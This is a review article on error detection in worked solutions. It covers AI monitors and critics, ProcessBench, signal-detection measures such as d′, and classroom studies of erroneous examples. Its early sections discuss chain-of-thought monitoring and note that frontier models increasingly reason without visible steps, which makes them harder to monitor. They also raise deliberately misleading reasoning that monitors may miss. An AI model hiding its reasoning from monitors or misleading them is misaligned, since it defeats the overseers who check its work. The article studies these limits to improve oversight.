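# Training people and AI models to catch errors in worked reasoning

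## Planted errors and how error detection is measured

Teachers sometimes give students a finished solution that contains a mistake and ask them to find, explain and correct it. AI developers use a similar exercise to train models that check other models' work, and it might also help train people who check AI output. Whether the exercise makes anyone better at spotting subtly wrong reasoning depends a good deal on what a study counts as "better".

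A checker might, for example, face a solution to a problem that asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°.

1. The cosine function repeats every 360°.
2. 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°, and n = 28.

Step 3 is wrong. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, but that symmetry gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ), whereas cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The right answer is 152. The error is easy to miss because everything around it is correct, including the remark about symmetry that introduces it.

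A worked example is a problem together with its full step-by-step solution. In *The influence of the order and congruency*, Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues (2022) define an erroneous example as a worked example with at least one incorrect step. In teaching material, the author normally includes that step on purpose, which makes it a planted error. The cosine slip is a natural error because a small language model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, made it without anyone asking for a mistake. It comes from *ProcessBench*, for which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems and had experts mark where each one first goes wrong.

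Researchers like planted errors because they already know where the errors are. Natural errors have to be found first, which is expensive. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, added more when the three disagreed, and dropped the solution if no three of five agreed, which removed about 30% of solutions. But planted errors may not resemble the mistakes models actually make, which is why *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) studies only natural errors.

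The checker may be a rater, a person whose job is to judge the quality or correctness of AI output. It may also be an AI monitor, a model that reads another model's reasoning or output and flags problems, or a critic, a model trained to point out specific errors in an answer. The text being checked is often a chain of thought, the reasoning steps that a language model writes out before or with its answer.

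### Why check written reasoning at all

A new problem has no answer key, so a checker has to rely mainly on the argument. Balcan, Blum and colleagues argue in *Verify to Amplify* (2026) that as models get better at producing long solutions, the bottleneck moves from generating candidates to verifying them. Checking also has a safety motive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, explains in its *Technical primer* (2026) that monitoring can reveal mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies in time to trigger automated safeguards or human review. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues for reading the reasoning in particular, because a model that "thinks" in human language may write down an intention to misbehave, although some misbehaviour will still go undetected.

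Ordinary reasoning errors serve as a stand-in for the harder problem of deliberately misleading reasoning. Models rarely misbehave on demand, as Yeadon and colleagues point out, but they do make mistakes in physics. A monitor that cannot tell a flawed derivation from a sound one is unlikely to do better when the derivation is deliberately misleading.

Formal proof checkers, which verify every step mechanically, work only on reasoning written in a formal language, and Balcan and colleagues note that they do not extend directly to the varied areas where people use language models. Checking is also limited because models do not write down all their reasoning. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's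 GPT-6 Astra did so on problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take such a student 6 minutes at most.

### Judging, locating, explaining, correcting

"Finding the error" can mean any of four tasks, and studies often mix them. With the cosine problem, a checker could judge that the solution is wrong, identify step 3 as the first wrong step, explain that the identity lacks a minus sign, or correct the step and get 152. A checker that can do one of these tasks may not be able to do the others.

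ProcessBench requires the checker to both judge a solution and locate its first error, by returning the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error because later steps become hard to classify. If a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3, and then does correct algebra with the 2, it is unclear whether the later lines are right or wrong. Balcan and colleagues' formal definition also uses only the first error. Their verifier checks step 1, then steps 1 and 2, then steps 1 to 3, and so on, each time deciding whether the newest step follows from what came before. The error is located at the first step the verifier rejects, and its later decisions are ignored.

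A checker can flag a flawed solution for the wrong reason, even though locating an error is, on that definition, just repeated judging. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight AI monitors 237 solutions to 79 very hard physics questions, without the reference answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed solutions that a monitor flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. It came to 0.637, where guessing would give 0.5. But the monitors both flagged the solution and correctly named the first false step for only 26% of the flawed solutions.

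Some of that gap reflects disagreement about where the error is. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six human annotators scored the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right, 86% on whether the reasoning contained an error, and only 43% on the exact step. Allowing for a difference of one step raised the last figure to 64%. Disagreement doesn't explain the whole gap, because even on the 19 solutions where the human annotators, a separate AI review and the final label all chose the same step, the monitors found it only 38% of the time.

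Studies also differ in what they count as an error. ProcessBench includes missing conditions and missing justifications, while Yeadon and colleagues do not mark a plausible claim as false just because its proof is missing. A checker that flags such gaps would therefore appear accurate under the ProcessBench rules but seem to raise too many false alarms under theirs.

A model can explain an error correctly but get no credit for locating it. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, describe a solution for tan 315° which states that sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant. A tutor built on GPT-4 quoted that claim and correctly explained that sine is negative and cosine positive there. It scored zero because it placed the error in step 3, while the human label was step 2. ProcessBench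 numbers its steps from 0, so the model may have been counting from 1. When only an exact step number is accepted, a model that understands the error but counts differently gets the same score as one that doesn't understand it.

Correcting an error is also a separate skill from finding it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) reported that language models generally struggled to find mistakes but could improve their output when told where the mistake was. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) gave the same test, a set of five task types such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, to newer models trained to reason at length, and these could locate errors that conventional models had missed. The distinction still matters when reading the literature, because an exercise that teaches people to repair a marked error does not necessarily teach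 them to find an unmarked one.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

Two rates measure performance on the simplest task, judging. The hit rate, also called recall, is the share of flawed items that a checker flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a checker can reach a hit rate of 100% by flagging everything. One monitor in the physics study, DeepSeek V4 Flash, flagged 94.5% of all solutions, which gave it a hit rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 92%. It would rank first of the eight monitors by hit rate. Fable 5, the monitor with the best balanced accuracy, had a hit rate of 73% and a false-alarm rate of 4%.

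Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse judgements of this kind, separates two things that the raw rates mix. Suppose each solution leaves the checker with some degree of suspicion, on average higher for flawed solutions than for sound ones, and the checker flags whatever exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages. Response bias is the checker's general readiness to say that something is wrong, and it depends on where the threshold sits. The formula for sensitivity is

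d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. One common measure of response bias, which *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) uses alongside d′, is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. A negative c means that the checker flags readily, a positive c that the checker holds back.

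For example, two raters might each see 100 flawed and 100 sound solutions. Rater A flags 80 of the flawed ones and 40 of the sound ones, so d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. Rater B flags 60 and 10, so d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.53. Rater A catches more errors but is worse at telling flawed solutions from sound ones.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 10% |
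| Sensitivity, d′ | about 1.1 | about 1.53 |
| Response bias, c | −0.29 | +0.51 |
| Share of flags that are correct, if 50% of solutions are flawed | 67% | 86% |
| Share of flags that are correct, if 5% of solutions are flawed | about 10% | 24% |

The bottom row matters most in practice, because tests often contain about as many flawed items as sound ones and real work may not. If 50 of 1,000 solutions are flawed, A catches 40 of them but also flags 380 of the 950 sound ones, so 40 of A's 420 flags are correct. B catches 30 and wrongly flags 95, so 30 of B's 125 flags are correct. Plain accuracy doesn't help here, because a checker who never flags anything would be right 95% of the time.

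A's ten extra catches may be worth its 285 extra false alarms. Balcan and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong step is often worse than rejecting a good one, because a system will build on the accepted error, whereas a rejected step usually requires only another attempt. But if missed errors are the concern, B with a lower threshold is still the better choice. If the normal-curve model holds, B could match A's 40 catches while wrongly flagging about 230 sound solutions instead of 380. Moving a threshold may take only an instruction, while raising d′ requires the checker to notice something in the reasoning that it missed before.

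*Represented but misread* (2026) found that an AI checker's threshold depends on the prompt as well as the model. When told what share of the texts fell into each class, base models adjusted too little, while further-trained versions of Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2 adjusted too much. A false-alarm rate measured with one prompt therefore may not hold with another.

A checker who flags all 20 of 20 flawed items has a hit rate of 100%, and z(1) is infinite. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, which gives 20.5/21, or 98%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applied this correction to people guessing whether their teammates were AI. The correction keeps the arithmetic finite but doesn't solve the problem of a test that is too easy. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, every model scored 100%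 on one class of items, so differences in d′ reflected only false alarms and could not separate sensitivity from bias.

### More suspicious or more discerning

Training on flawed material can make a checker more suspicious without improving their ability to tell flawed solutions from sound ones. Someone who has just spent an hour on solutions that all contained a mistake has good reason to expect another, and on a test with only flawed solutions, that expectation would look like skill. A study therefore has to test on sound solutions too. A rough warning sign that a checker has only become more suspicious is that hits and false alarms rise together. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) uses this sign for a different kind of model judgement.

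This happens to people in real training programmes. *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse* tested novices on case scenarios before and after training. The trained group's hit rate rose from 67% to 85%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 44%. The untrained control group's hit rate stayed at 69%, while its false-alarm rate fell from 44% to 33%. Both groups gained the same 0.05 on A′, the study's measure of sensitivity, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though only the trained group's hit rate rose. Their biases shifted in opposite directions, with the trained novices becoming readier to see abuse and the controls less ready.

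The best-documented case is the Bad News game, in which players learn about misinformation by producing it. Early evaluators found that players rated false posts as less believable after the game, and interpreted this as improved detection. One of these evaluations used 18 false tweets and only 3 true ones. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, ran four parallel replications of it with 353 students, raising the number of true tweets to 8 and having a control group play Tetris. Belief in false tweets fell again, this time by 0.58 standard deviations, but belief in true tweets also fell, by 0.51. The students' ability to tell the two apart did not change detectably, and the data favoured "no effect" on it by about eight to one.

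The wider record is more mixed. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) lists 14 experiments. In six of them, players became more sceptical, at least of some headlines, without getting better at telling true from false. In another six, players did get better at this, but by less than 0.2 standard deviations in all but one experiment. In one of these six, players who also completed feedback exercises improved by 0.06 standard deviations, while those who only played the game did not improve. The shift towards blanket suspicion may well be weaker for worked solutions, because readers can rework a line of algebra, while a tweet gives them little to check.

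Two of the apparent gains had another explanation. In one experiment, the true headlines had already received wide coverage, so participants knew they were true before the training began. In the other, which tested Indian participants, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, and the later set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated that design with 150 Indian participants, swapping the two sets for about half of them, and found no improvement in discrimination. Both problems, familiar items and test sets of unequal difficulty, could arise just as easily with worked solutions.

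## What students gain from finding and explaining errors

Most controlled experiments on planted errors took place in mathematics lessons. The researchers wanted to teach mathematics, so they usually tested whether studying someone else's mistakes helped students later solve more problems correctly. One long series of experiments used a web-based tutor for decimal numbers built by Bruce McLaren's group at Carnegie Mellon University.

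### The exercise in the decimal tutor

A student using the tutor might see the sequence 0.0, 0.4, 0.8 followed by two blanks, which another student has filled in with .12 and .16. The researchers attributed these mistakes to a fictional student to avoid embarrassing a real one.

Sumeracki's *Learning Math from Errors* describes a computer tutor that gives students wrong solutions to correct. In one example, the student types the correct answers, 1.2 and 1.6, and then picks explanations from a list for both the correct answer and the mistake. The mistake comes from treating the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, so that 4 and 8 are followed by 12 and 16. The tutor gives feedback along the way. Students work through 36 problems in sets of three, correcting two wrong solutions in each set and then solving one problem themselves.

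The researchers built the examples around misconceptions that students commonly hold. For example, a student who treats decimals as whole numbers will think that 0.25 is larger than 0.7, because 25 is larger than 7. Students may therefore see a mistake they would have made themselves, whereas people rating AI output may see errors they would never make.

Students mainly practise explaining and correcting errors in this exercise. They don't have to judge whether the solution is wrong, because the tutor presents it as wrong, and they have little searching to do to find the error, because the answer has only two numbers.

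### Three experiments on decimals

The first experiment, reported in *Can Erroneous Examples Help Middle-School Students Learn Decimals?* (Isotani, Adams and colleagues, 2011), compared three lessons among 255 students in sixth to eighth grade, roughly ages 11 to 14. One group studied erroneous examples, another studied correct worked examples, and a third solved problems with some support. Students improved from pretest to posttest, but those who studied erroneous examples did no better than the others. Misconceptions became less common during the lesson, especially among students who studied correct worked examples.

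Isotani and colleagues considered several reasons. Erroneous examples might be less effective than researchers had assumed, the team might have presented them badly, or a method that works in the laboratory might not work in a classroom. They redesigned the materials and tried again.

The 36-problem exercise comes from the next experiment, which involved 208 students and was reported by Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) in *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*. The comparison group solved all 36 problems, answered multiple-choice questions about the solutions and received feedback. Both groups therefore worked on the same problems and had to think about explanations, but the erroneous-examples group saw most of the problems already solved incorrectly by someone else.

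The two groups' test scores did not differ significantly right after the lessons, but a week later the erroneous-example group scored higher by d = 0.62. This is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, not d′. If scores follow a normal curve, the average student in the erroneous-example group scored above about 73% of the comparison group. Students in the erroneous-example group were also better at judging whether their own test answers were correct (d = 0.49), but they liked the lessons less.

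McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015), in *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*, repeated the experiment with 390 students. They again found no difference on the immediate test and an advantage on the delayed one. The delayed advantage was d = 0.33, measured on gains from the pretest, which puts the average student who studied erroneous examples ahead of about 63% of the comparison group. This larger study suggests a more modest benefit than the earlier one, although gains and raw test scores are not strictly comparable.

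The delayed advantage appeared in two separate samples, which makes a fluke less likely. *Erroneous examples as desirable difficulty*, a short paper by Adams, McLaren and colleagues, groups erroneous examples with other methods that make learning harder at the time but improve scores on later tests. If the paper is right, a study that tests students straight after the exercise may miss most of the effect.

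The two successful experiments show that correcting wrong solutions can help students more than solving the same problems, at least after a week. Neither experiment had a group that studied correct worked examples, so we can't tell whether students needed to see errors or whether correct solutions with similar questions would have helped just as much.

### Why studying a mistake might help

One argument for worked examples is that they demand less of working memory, the small amount of information that a person can hold in mind at once. According to *Erroneous examples versus problem solving* (Adams, Durkin and colleagues, 2012), a student solving a problem has to keep comparing the current state with the goal, while a student reading a written solution can use that capacity to understand the steps. An erroneous example loses some of this advantage because the student can't simply follow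 it, so it needs to offer some other benefit.

Finding and explaining errors might make students stop and think. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from errors?*, suggest that a correct solution can easily give readers the illusion that they understand it. A wrong step conflicts with what they know, and the confusion may push them to process the material more deeply. This works only if they resolve the confusion.

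The decimal tutor's logs offer little support for the idea that confusion itself helps students learn. In *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019) built software that inferred from students' recorded actions when they were confused or frustrated, treating the two as one state. Students given erroneous examples spent more time in that state, as expected. But the more time students spent in it, the worse they did on both the immediate and delayed tests. This relationship was weaker but still negative in the erroneous-example group.

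Richey and colleagues concluded that students learned more from erroneous examples despite the confusion and frustration, not because of them. The correlation between confusion and lower scores doesn't prove that confusion did harm, since students who find decimals hard are likely both to get confused and to score badly. Still, it gives teachers no reason to make the exercise more confusing on purpose.

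Studying a mistake may also weaken the misconception behind it. Barbieri and Silla (2023), in *Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures*, draw on the psychologist Robert Siegler's theory that people know several strategies for the same kind of problem, which compete each time they face one. Understanding why one strategy fails should make a student less likely to choose it again. Researchers call knowledge of what doesn't work "negative knowledge". Some teachers worry that students will instead pick up the mistakes they are shown.

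The benefit might also come from self-explanation, the act of explaining to oneself why a step is right or wrong. Zhang and Fiorella's *An integrated model of learning from errors* proposes that detecting and correcting their own mistakes helps students because it leads to self-explanation. Prompting students to self-explain improves learning in general, with an average benefit of g = 0.55 in a meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues (2018), as reported by Clearing House Unterricht (2023), a German service that summarises education research for teachers. Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. But if self-explanation produces the benefit, errors may be only one of several ways to prompt it, and questions about a correct solution might work just as well.

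### A test with quadratic equations

Barbieri and Booth (2020) ran an experiment that can separate some of these explanations because it included both correct and incorrect examples. They randomly assigned 206 algebra students, mostly aged 13 to 14, to four groups within their own classes. Over several weeks, the students completed four worksheets on quadratic equations. The worksheets for the three groups with examples contained 12 of them, each followed by a similar problem to solve.

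One example uses x² + 8x − 48 = 0. To factor it, a student needs two numbers that multiply to −48 and add up to 8, which are 12 and −4. The numbers 24 and −2 also multiply to −48, but they add up to 22. The groups saw different versions of this example, with a fictional student named Himanshu:

| Group | Solution shown | Question asked | Knowledge of equation features, compared with control | Equation solving, compared with control |
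|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed error | Wrong, with 24 and −2 | Why are 24 and −2 wrong? | Better | Better |
| Potential error | Correct, with 12 and −4 | Why would 24 and −2 be wrong? | Better | No clear difference |
| Correct explanation | Correct, with 12 and −4 | Why did Himanshu use 12 and −4? | Better | No clear difference |
| Control | None; students solve the equation | None | | |

On the test of equation features, students answered questions such as whether the graph of a given equation has a maximum, which depends on the sign of the x² term. All three example groups outscored the control group on this test by similar amounts. Only the displayed-error group outscored the control group at solving equations, but it did not significantly outperform the other two example groups. The experiment therefore did not show that students learn to solve equations better from wrong solutions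 than from correct ones.

Barbieri and Silla reexamined the students' worksheets to find out why the examples had helped. They used mediation analysis, which tests whether a treatment changes something measured along the way and whether that change predicts the final result. They measured misconceptions by counting how often students made the targeted mistake on the practice problem after each example. They measured self-explanation by coding whether students' written explanations dealt with the steps of a procedure or the concepts behind it.

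All three example groups made fewer of the targeted mistakes than the control group, and students who made fewer of these mistakes tended to score better on the features test. The students who saw wrong solutions did not copy them, which should reassure teachers who worry about this. But they did not give up their misconceptions significantly faster than students who saw only correct solutions. Barbieri and Silla had expected wrong solutions to help more with this, and the result counts against the idea that people need to see a misconception applied before they give it up.

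The self-explanation result is less clear. Students who saw wrong solutions wrote slightly more explanations about procedures than the other two example groups (p = 0.051), and students who wrote more of these explanations tended to solve equations better. The indirect effect of wrong solutions on equation solving, through procedural explanations, was small and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). Explanations about concepts did not predict equation solving.

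Barbieri and Silla describe both paths as important mechanisms in their abstract, which seems too strong for the second. The analysis compared the displayed-error group with the other two example groups, because the control group had written no explanations, but those groups had not differed significantly in equation solving. Students were also randomly assigned only to worksheets, not to writing procedural explanations, so those who wrote them may simply have been better at algebra.

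Another possible explanation is feedback. The teachers gave no systematic feedback in any group, but students with examples, unlike those in the control group, could compare the example with their own work on the next problem. About a quarter of the final tests were missing, mostly for ordinary reasons such as absences. The analysis assumed that missing the test was unrelated to how a student would have scored.

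### Prior knowledge, marked errors and practice in explaining

Finding an error requires some knowledge of what the correct solution looks like. In *Finding and fixing errors in worked examples* (Große and Renkl, 2007), university students explained correct and incorrect solutions to probability problems. *Refuting Misconceptions* (Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) reports that students who already knew a good deal about probability learned more from the incorrect solutions, while those who knew little learned from them only when the researchers had marked the errors. According to *Do Novices and Advanced Students benefit from Erroneous Examples differently?* (Chen, Mitrovic and Mathews, 2016), the stronger students benefited on far transfer, meaning problems unlike those they had practised, and marking the errors did not help them.

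Working memory may explain the difference. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues point out that a student facing an unmarked error has to recall the correct steps, keep them in mind, identify the step that doesn't fit, explain what is wrong with it and correct it. A student who is unsure of the correct steps gets stuck early. When the error is marked, students still have to explain it but don't have to search for it. Having to find the error therefore hindered learning for the weaker students in this experiment. Raters who are new to a subject might also do better to start with marked errors, although their job will eventually require them to find unmarked ones.

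Results differ on which students benefit from erroneous examples. Heemsoth and Heinze (2014) taught sixth-graders to multiply and divide fractions over 11 lessons, using either correct or erroneous examples. The stronger students learned more about fractions from erroneous examples, and the weaker students learned more from correct ones. The decimal tutor helped weaker and stronger students about equally. In an earlier algebra study by Barbieri and Booth, incorrect examples especially helped students with little prior knowledge.

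The amount of help students received may explain some of this. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues note that nearly all the studies in which prior knowledge mattered used paper materials. The decimal tutor offered a list of possible explanations and immediate feedback, which may have helped weaker students in the way that marking the errors did in the probability experiment. In *Erroneous examples* (2012), Tsovaltzi, Melis and McLaren tested the role of help directly. Their three studies on fractions compared problem solving with erroneous examples, which students studied either with or without help in finding and correcting the errors. With help, ninth- and tenth-graders gained in skill and understanding, and sixth-graders became better at monitoring their own thinking. Seventh-graders showed no effect.

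Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a systematic review of 40 studies in mathematics, medicine and science. According to *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, they found that the benefits depend strongly on the prompts and feedback, the complexity of the task and the student's prior knowledge.

Students may also need to learn how to analyse an error. Wang and colleagues tested this with 91 medical students in China who were taking a statistics course. For ten weeks, all of them explained errors in erroneous examples during class. In one group, the instructors first thought aloud as they worked out what was wrong with a simple erroneous example. In the other, they demonstrated correct worked examples instead.

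The students who had watched instructors analyse errors averaged 78.0 on the mid-term exam, against 74.3 for the others. The demonstrations ended after the mid-term, but the gap was slightly larger on the final exam (77.5 against 72.5). Both differences exceed one standard deviation, which is very large for a change in teaching method. The same instructors taught both groups and knew which group saw the demonstrations, so some of the gap may come from other differences in how they taught.

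Because both groups worked with erroneous examples, the trial did not test whether erroneous examples are better than correct ones. It suggests that people miss much of the possible benefit when they are only given flawed solutions and asked what is wrong. The demonstrations also led students to put more effort into monitoring their own understanding, but this effort did not explain their higher scores, so the reason for the improvement remains unclear.

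A test of an online fractions tutor had a less encouraging result. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues had 75 undergraduates work through six word problems in 20 minutes. For 39 of them, each problem began with a fictional character's wrong answer. These students picked the character's error from three options, solved the problem correctly and chose advice for the character. The other 36 solved the same problems without the wrong answers. Both groups improved, and their gains did not differ significantly.

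The data were 2.82 times as likely if the two tutors were equally good as if one was better, which statisticians regard as weak evidence that they were equally good. On an 18-point test, students who started with low scores gained 5.6 points with erroneous examples and 3.5 without, while students who started with high scores gained 1.0 with them and 2.0 without. This difference in effect between the two groups just missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). Students also took the test straight after the exercise, when the decimal experiments had found no advantage either, so the experiment is a poor test of whether erroneous examples have lasting benefits.

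### An average effect of 0.136

*A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers. The experiments compared erroneous examples with correct examples or with problem solving. Since many papers reported several results, often from the same students, the analysis used a method that does not treat the results as independent. On average, erroneous examples improved learning by g = 0.136, a statistically significant effect that Alemdag and colleagues call weak.

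An effect of 0.136 means that the average student given erroneous examples did better than about 55% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. On an exam with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is an advantage of about 2 points. If one student were drawn at random from each group, the student given erroneous examples would score higher about 54% of the time.

An effect this small is hard to detect in a single experiment. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 850 students in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The largest decimal experiment had 390 students in total. The fraction experiment had 75, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about 0.65 or more. Adjusting for pretest scores makes experiments more sensitive than these figures suggest, but it's still unsurprising that some found a benefit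 and others didn't. Small studies that find a significant effect will also tend to overestimate it.

The 0.136 is the extra benefit of erroneous examples over another, sometimes strong, way of learning the same material, so it measures something different from the 0.55 for self-explanation prompts. In *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) combined 55 studies and found that worked examples improved mathematics performance by 0.48 on average. Studies that used only correct examples showed larger effects than studies that included incorrect ones. Someone choosing between correct and erroneous examples therefore can't assume that the erroneous ones will be better. The 0.136 average doesn't isolate that choice, because it also includes comparisons between erroneous examples and problem solving.

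Alemdag and colleagues found larger effects when the materials prompted students to explain the error or explained it for them than when they did neither. This fits the probability experiment, where weaker students benefited once they no longer had to find the error. The finding also suggests that students can learn from a planted error without working out for themselves what is wrong.

Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues found the reverse for worked examples in general, with smaller effects in studies that added self-explanation prompts. The two results may be compatible. A correct solution already shows the student what to do, so a prompt may add work but little information. Students who see a wrong solution without any explanation may not know what was wrong or what the right step was. But both findings come from comparing studies that also differed in their students, subjects and tests.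 An experiment that randomly assigned students to correct or wrong solutions, with or without prompts, would be more convincing.

### Solving problems and detecting errors

Most of these experiments tested whether students could solve problems, but a rater's job is to detect errors. Even researchers who study detection may treat it mainly as a step towards learning the subject. For instance, Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples* that how accurately students find and correct errors would help explain how much they learn.

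Skill at solving problems and skill at finding errors can develop separately. In Heemsoth and Heinze's fraction lessons, students given erroneous examples came to understand incorrect strategies better, even though the weaker students among them would have learned more about fractions from correct examples. A test of problem solving alone would not have measured this gain. The average of 0.136 therefore doesn't estimate how much the exercise improves error detection. That effect could be larger, because finding errors is closer to what the students practised, or it could be zero.

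Chen and colleagues came closer to testing detection. They taught SQL, a language for querying databases, through 20 tasks. One group alternated between correct worked examples and problems. The other group did the same, except that half of its worked examples contained errors. The final test included two incorrect queries for students to fix. Novices' scores on these queries rose from 39% to 88% with erroneous examples and from 42% to 57% without them.

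However, each group had only six novices, and 38 of the 64 students who began the study did not finish the final test. Across all the remaining students, the difference in improvement on this task was large but not quite significant (p = 0.063). The students had also been told that both queries were wrong, so the test measured whether they could find and repair an error they knew was there, and it could not measure false alarms.

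The decimal students' better judgement of their own answers is also relevant, since they had to decide whether each answer was right. But checking one's own short answer to a decimal problem is quite different from reading a stranger's argument. Depending on how researchers score these judgements, the scores can also rise simply because students get more answers right. If a student is confident about every answer, that confidence will be justified more often once they know more about decimals, even if they are no better at noticing mistakes.

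The original plan for the decimal project included a more direct test. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Adapterrex* (2009), the US government's description of the project's grant, says the researchers would show students worked examples before and after the lessons and ask whether each was correct. With both correct and incorrect examples, the researchers could have calculated a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The main results of the decimal experiments are instead scores on decimal problems and students' judgements of their own answers.

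## Whether practice carries over to new errors and new tasks

Raters will mostly encounter errors that weren't in their training exercises, so practice on planted errors is useful only if it also helps them catch unfamiliar ones. The same is true for AI critics trained on planted errors. Psychologists call this carry-over "transfer". They call it near transfer when the new task closely resembles the practised one and far transfer when it doesn't.

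Suppose a rater has practised on the faulty cosine solution, in which one step treats cos(180° − θ) as equal to cos θ. The easiest test would put the same false identity in a problem with a different angle. A harder one would stay within trigonometry but contain another mistake, such as dividing both sides of an equation by cos x without checking that cos x isn't zero. The hardest would move to another field, for example with a report of a medical trial in which doctors chose which patients received the new drug. There, the rater could carry over at most a general habit, such as asking what justifies each step.

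Wong (2023), in *Deliberate Erring Improves Far Transfer of Learning More Than Errorless Elaboration*, lists three things learners must do for transfer to succeed: recognise that something they learned earlier is relevant, recall it correctly and apply it to the new case. Recognition is likely to be hard for raters because they usually get no hint about which kind of error to look for, or whether there is one.

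### Four ways to practise unbiased reasoning

Van Peppen, Verkoeijen and colleagues ran the most direct classroom test of transfer, reported in *Enhancing students’ critical thinking skills* (2021). They taught 170 first-year students at a Dutch university of applied sciences to avoid two common reasoning errors.

One error was judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Suppose, for example, that everything you can smoke is healthy, and that you can smoke cigarettes. It follows that cigarettes are healthy. This argument is valid although its first premise is false, but most people call it invalid because they know the conclusion is wrong. The other error was judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, which they can never be. People tend to make this mistake when the two things seem connected, like old age and heart attacks.

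All the students watched a 12-minute video that included two correct worked examples. They then did four practice tasks, two on each error, in one of four randomly assigned groups:

- The comparison group saw a correct and an incorrect solution side by side, and identified the incorrect one and its wrong step.
- The correct-example group explained why the steps of a correct solution were right.
- The erroneous-example group located the wrong step in an incorrect solution and supplied the right answer.
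- The practice-problem group solved the problems themselves and justified their answers.

The tests consisted of learned tasks, which were new problems of the two practised types, and transfer tasks, which involved two errors the students had not practised. In one of these errors, people test a rule by looking for cases that confirm it when they should look for cases that could disprove it. In the other, they judge how likely something is from a single case and ignore the relevant statistics. Both kinds of task came from the broad areas of logic and statistics, so the tests covered new errors but not new fields.

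| Average share correct | Comparison | Correct examples | Erroneous examples | Practice problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned tasks, before training | 26% | 26% | 28% | 29% |
| Learned tasks, right after | 48% | 51% | 47% | 57% |
| Learned tasks, 3 weeks later | 53% | 56% | 52% | 62% |
| Learned tasks, 9 months later | 60% | 68% | 59% | 65% |
| Transfer tasks, right after | 16% | 21% | 18% | 18% |
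| Transfer tasks, 3 weeks later | 21% | 21% | 16% | 22% |
| Transfer tasks, 9 months later | 26% | 27% | 21% | 26% |

On the learned tasks, the average score rose from 27% to 50% right after training and by about another five percentage points over the next three weeks. The 155 students who took the three-week test therefore had not forgotten what they learned. Only 82 students took the nine-month test, and they had attended three more lessons on critical thinking by then, so their further improvement can't be attributed to the exercise.

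Students got only about a fifth of the answers right on the transfer tasks, both immediately after the training and three weeks later. With scores this low, any gain from the training must have been small. The experiment can't show whether there was any gain, because students weren't tested on these tasks beforehand and every group received some instruction.

The four groups did not differ significantly on either kind of task at any point. Van Peppen and colleagues had expected the comparison group to do best. Students who found and corrected errors in erroneous examples spent about 14 minutes on the practice tasks, while those who solved problems spent about 8 and rated the work as less effortful.

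The exercise may have been too hard for many students in the erroneous-example group to acquire a skill they could transfer. They averaged 3.5 out of 8 points during practice, so they often failed to find, correct or explain the error.

The experiment could rule out a medium difference between the groups more reliably than a small one. Van Peppen and colleagues calculated that their comparison of scores before and right after training had a 42% chance of detecting a small effect and a more than 99% chance of detecting a medium one. The 2025 meta-analysis found that erroneous examples had an average benefit of only 0.136, which this experiment would probably have missed.

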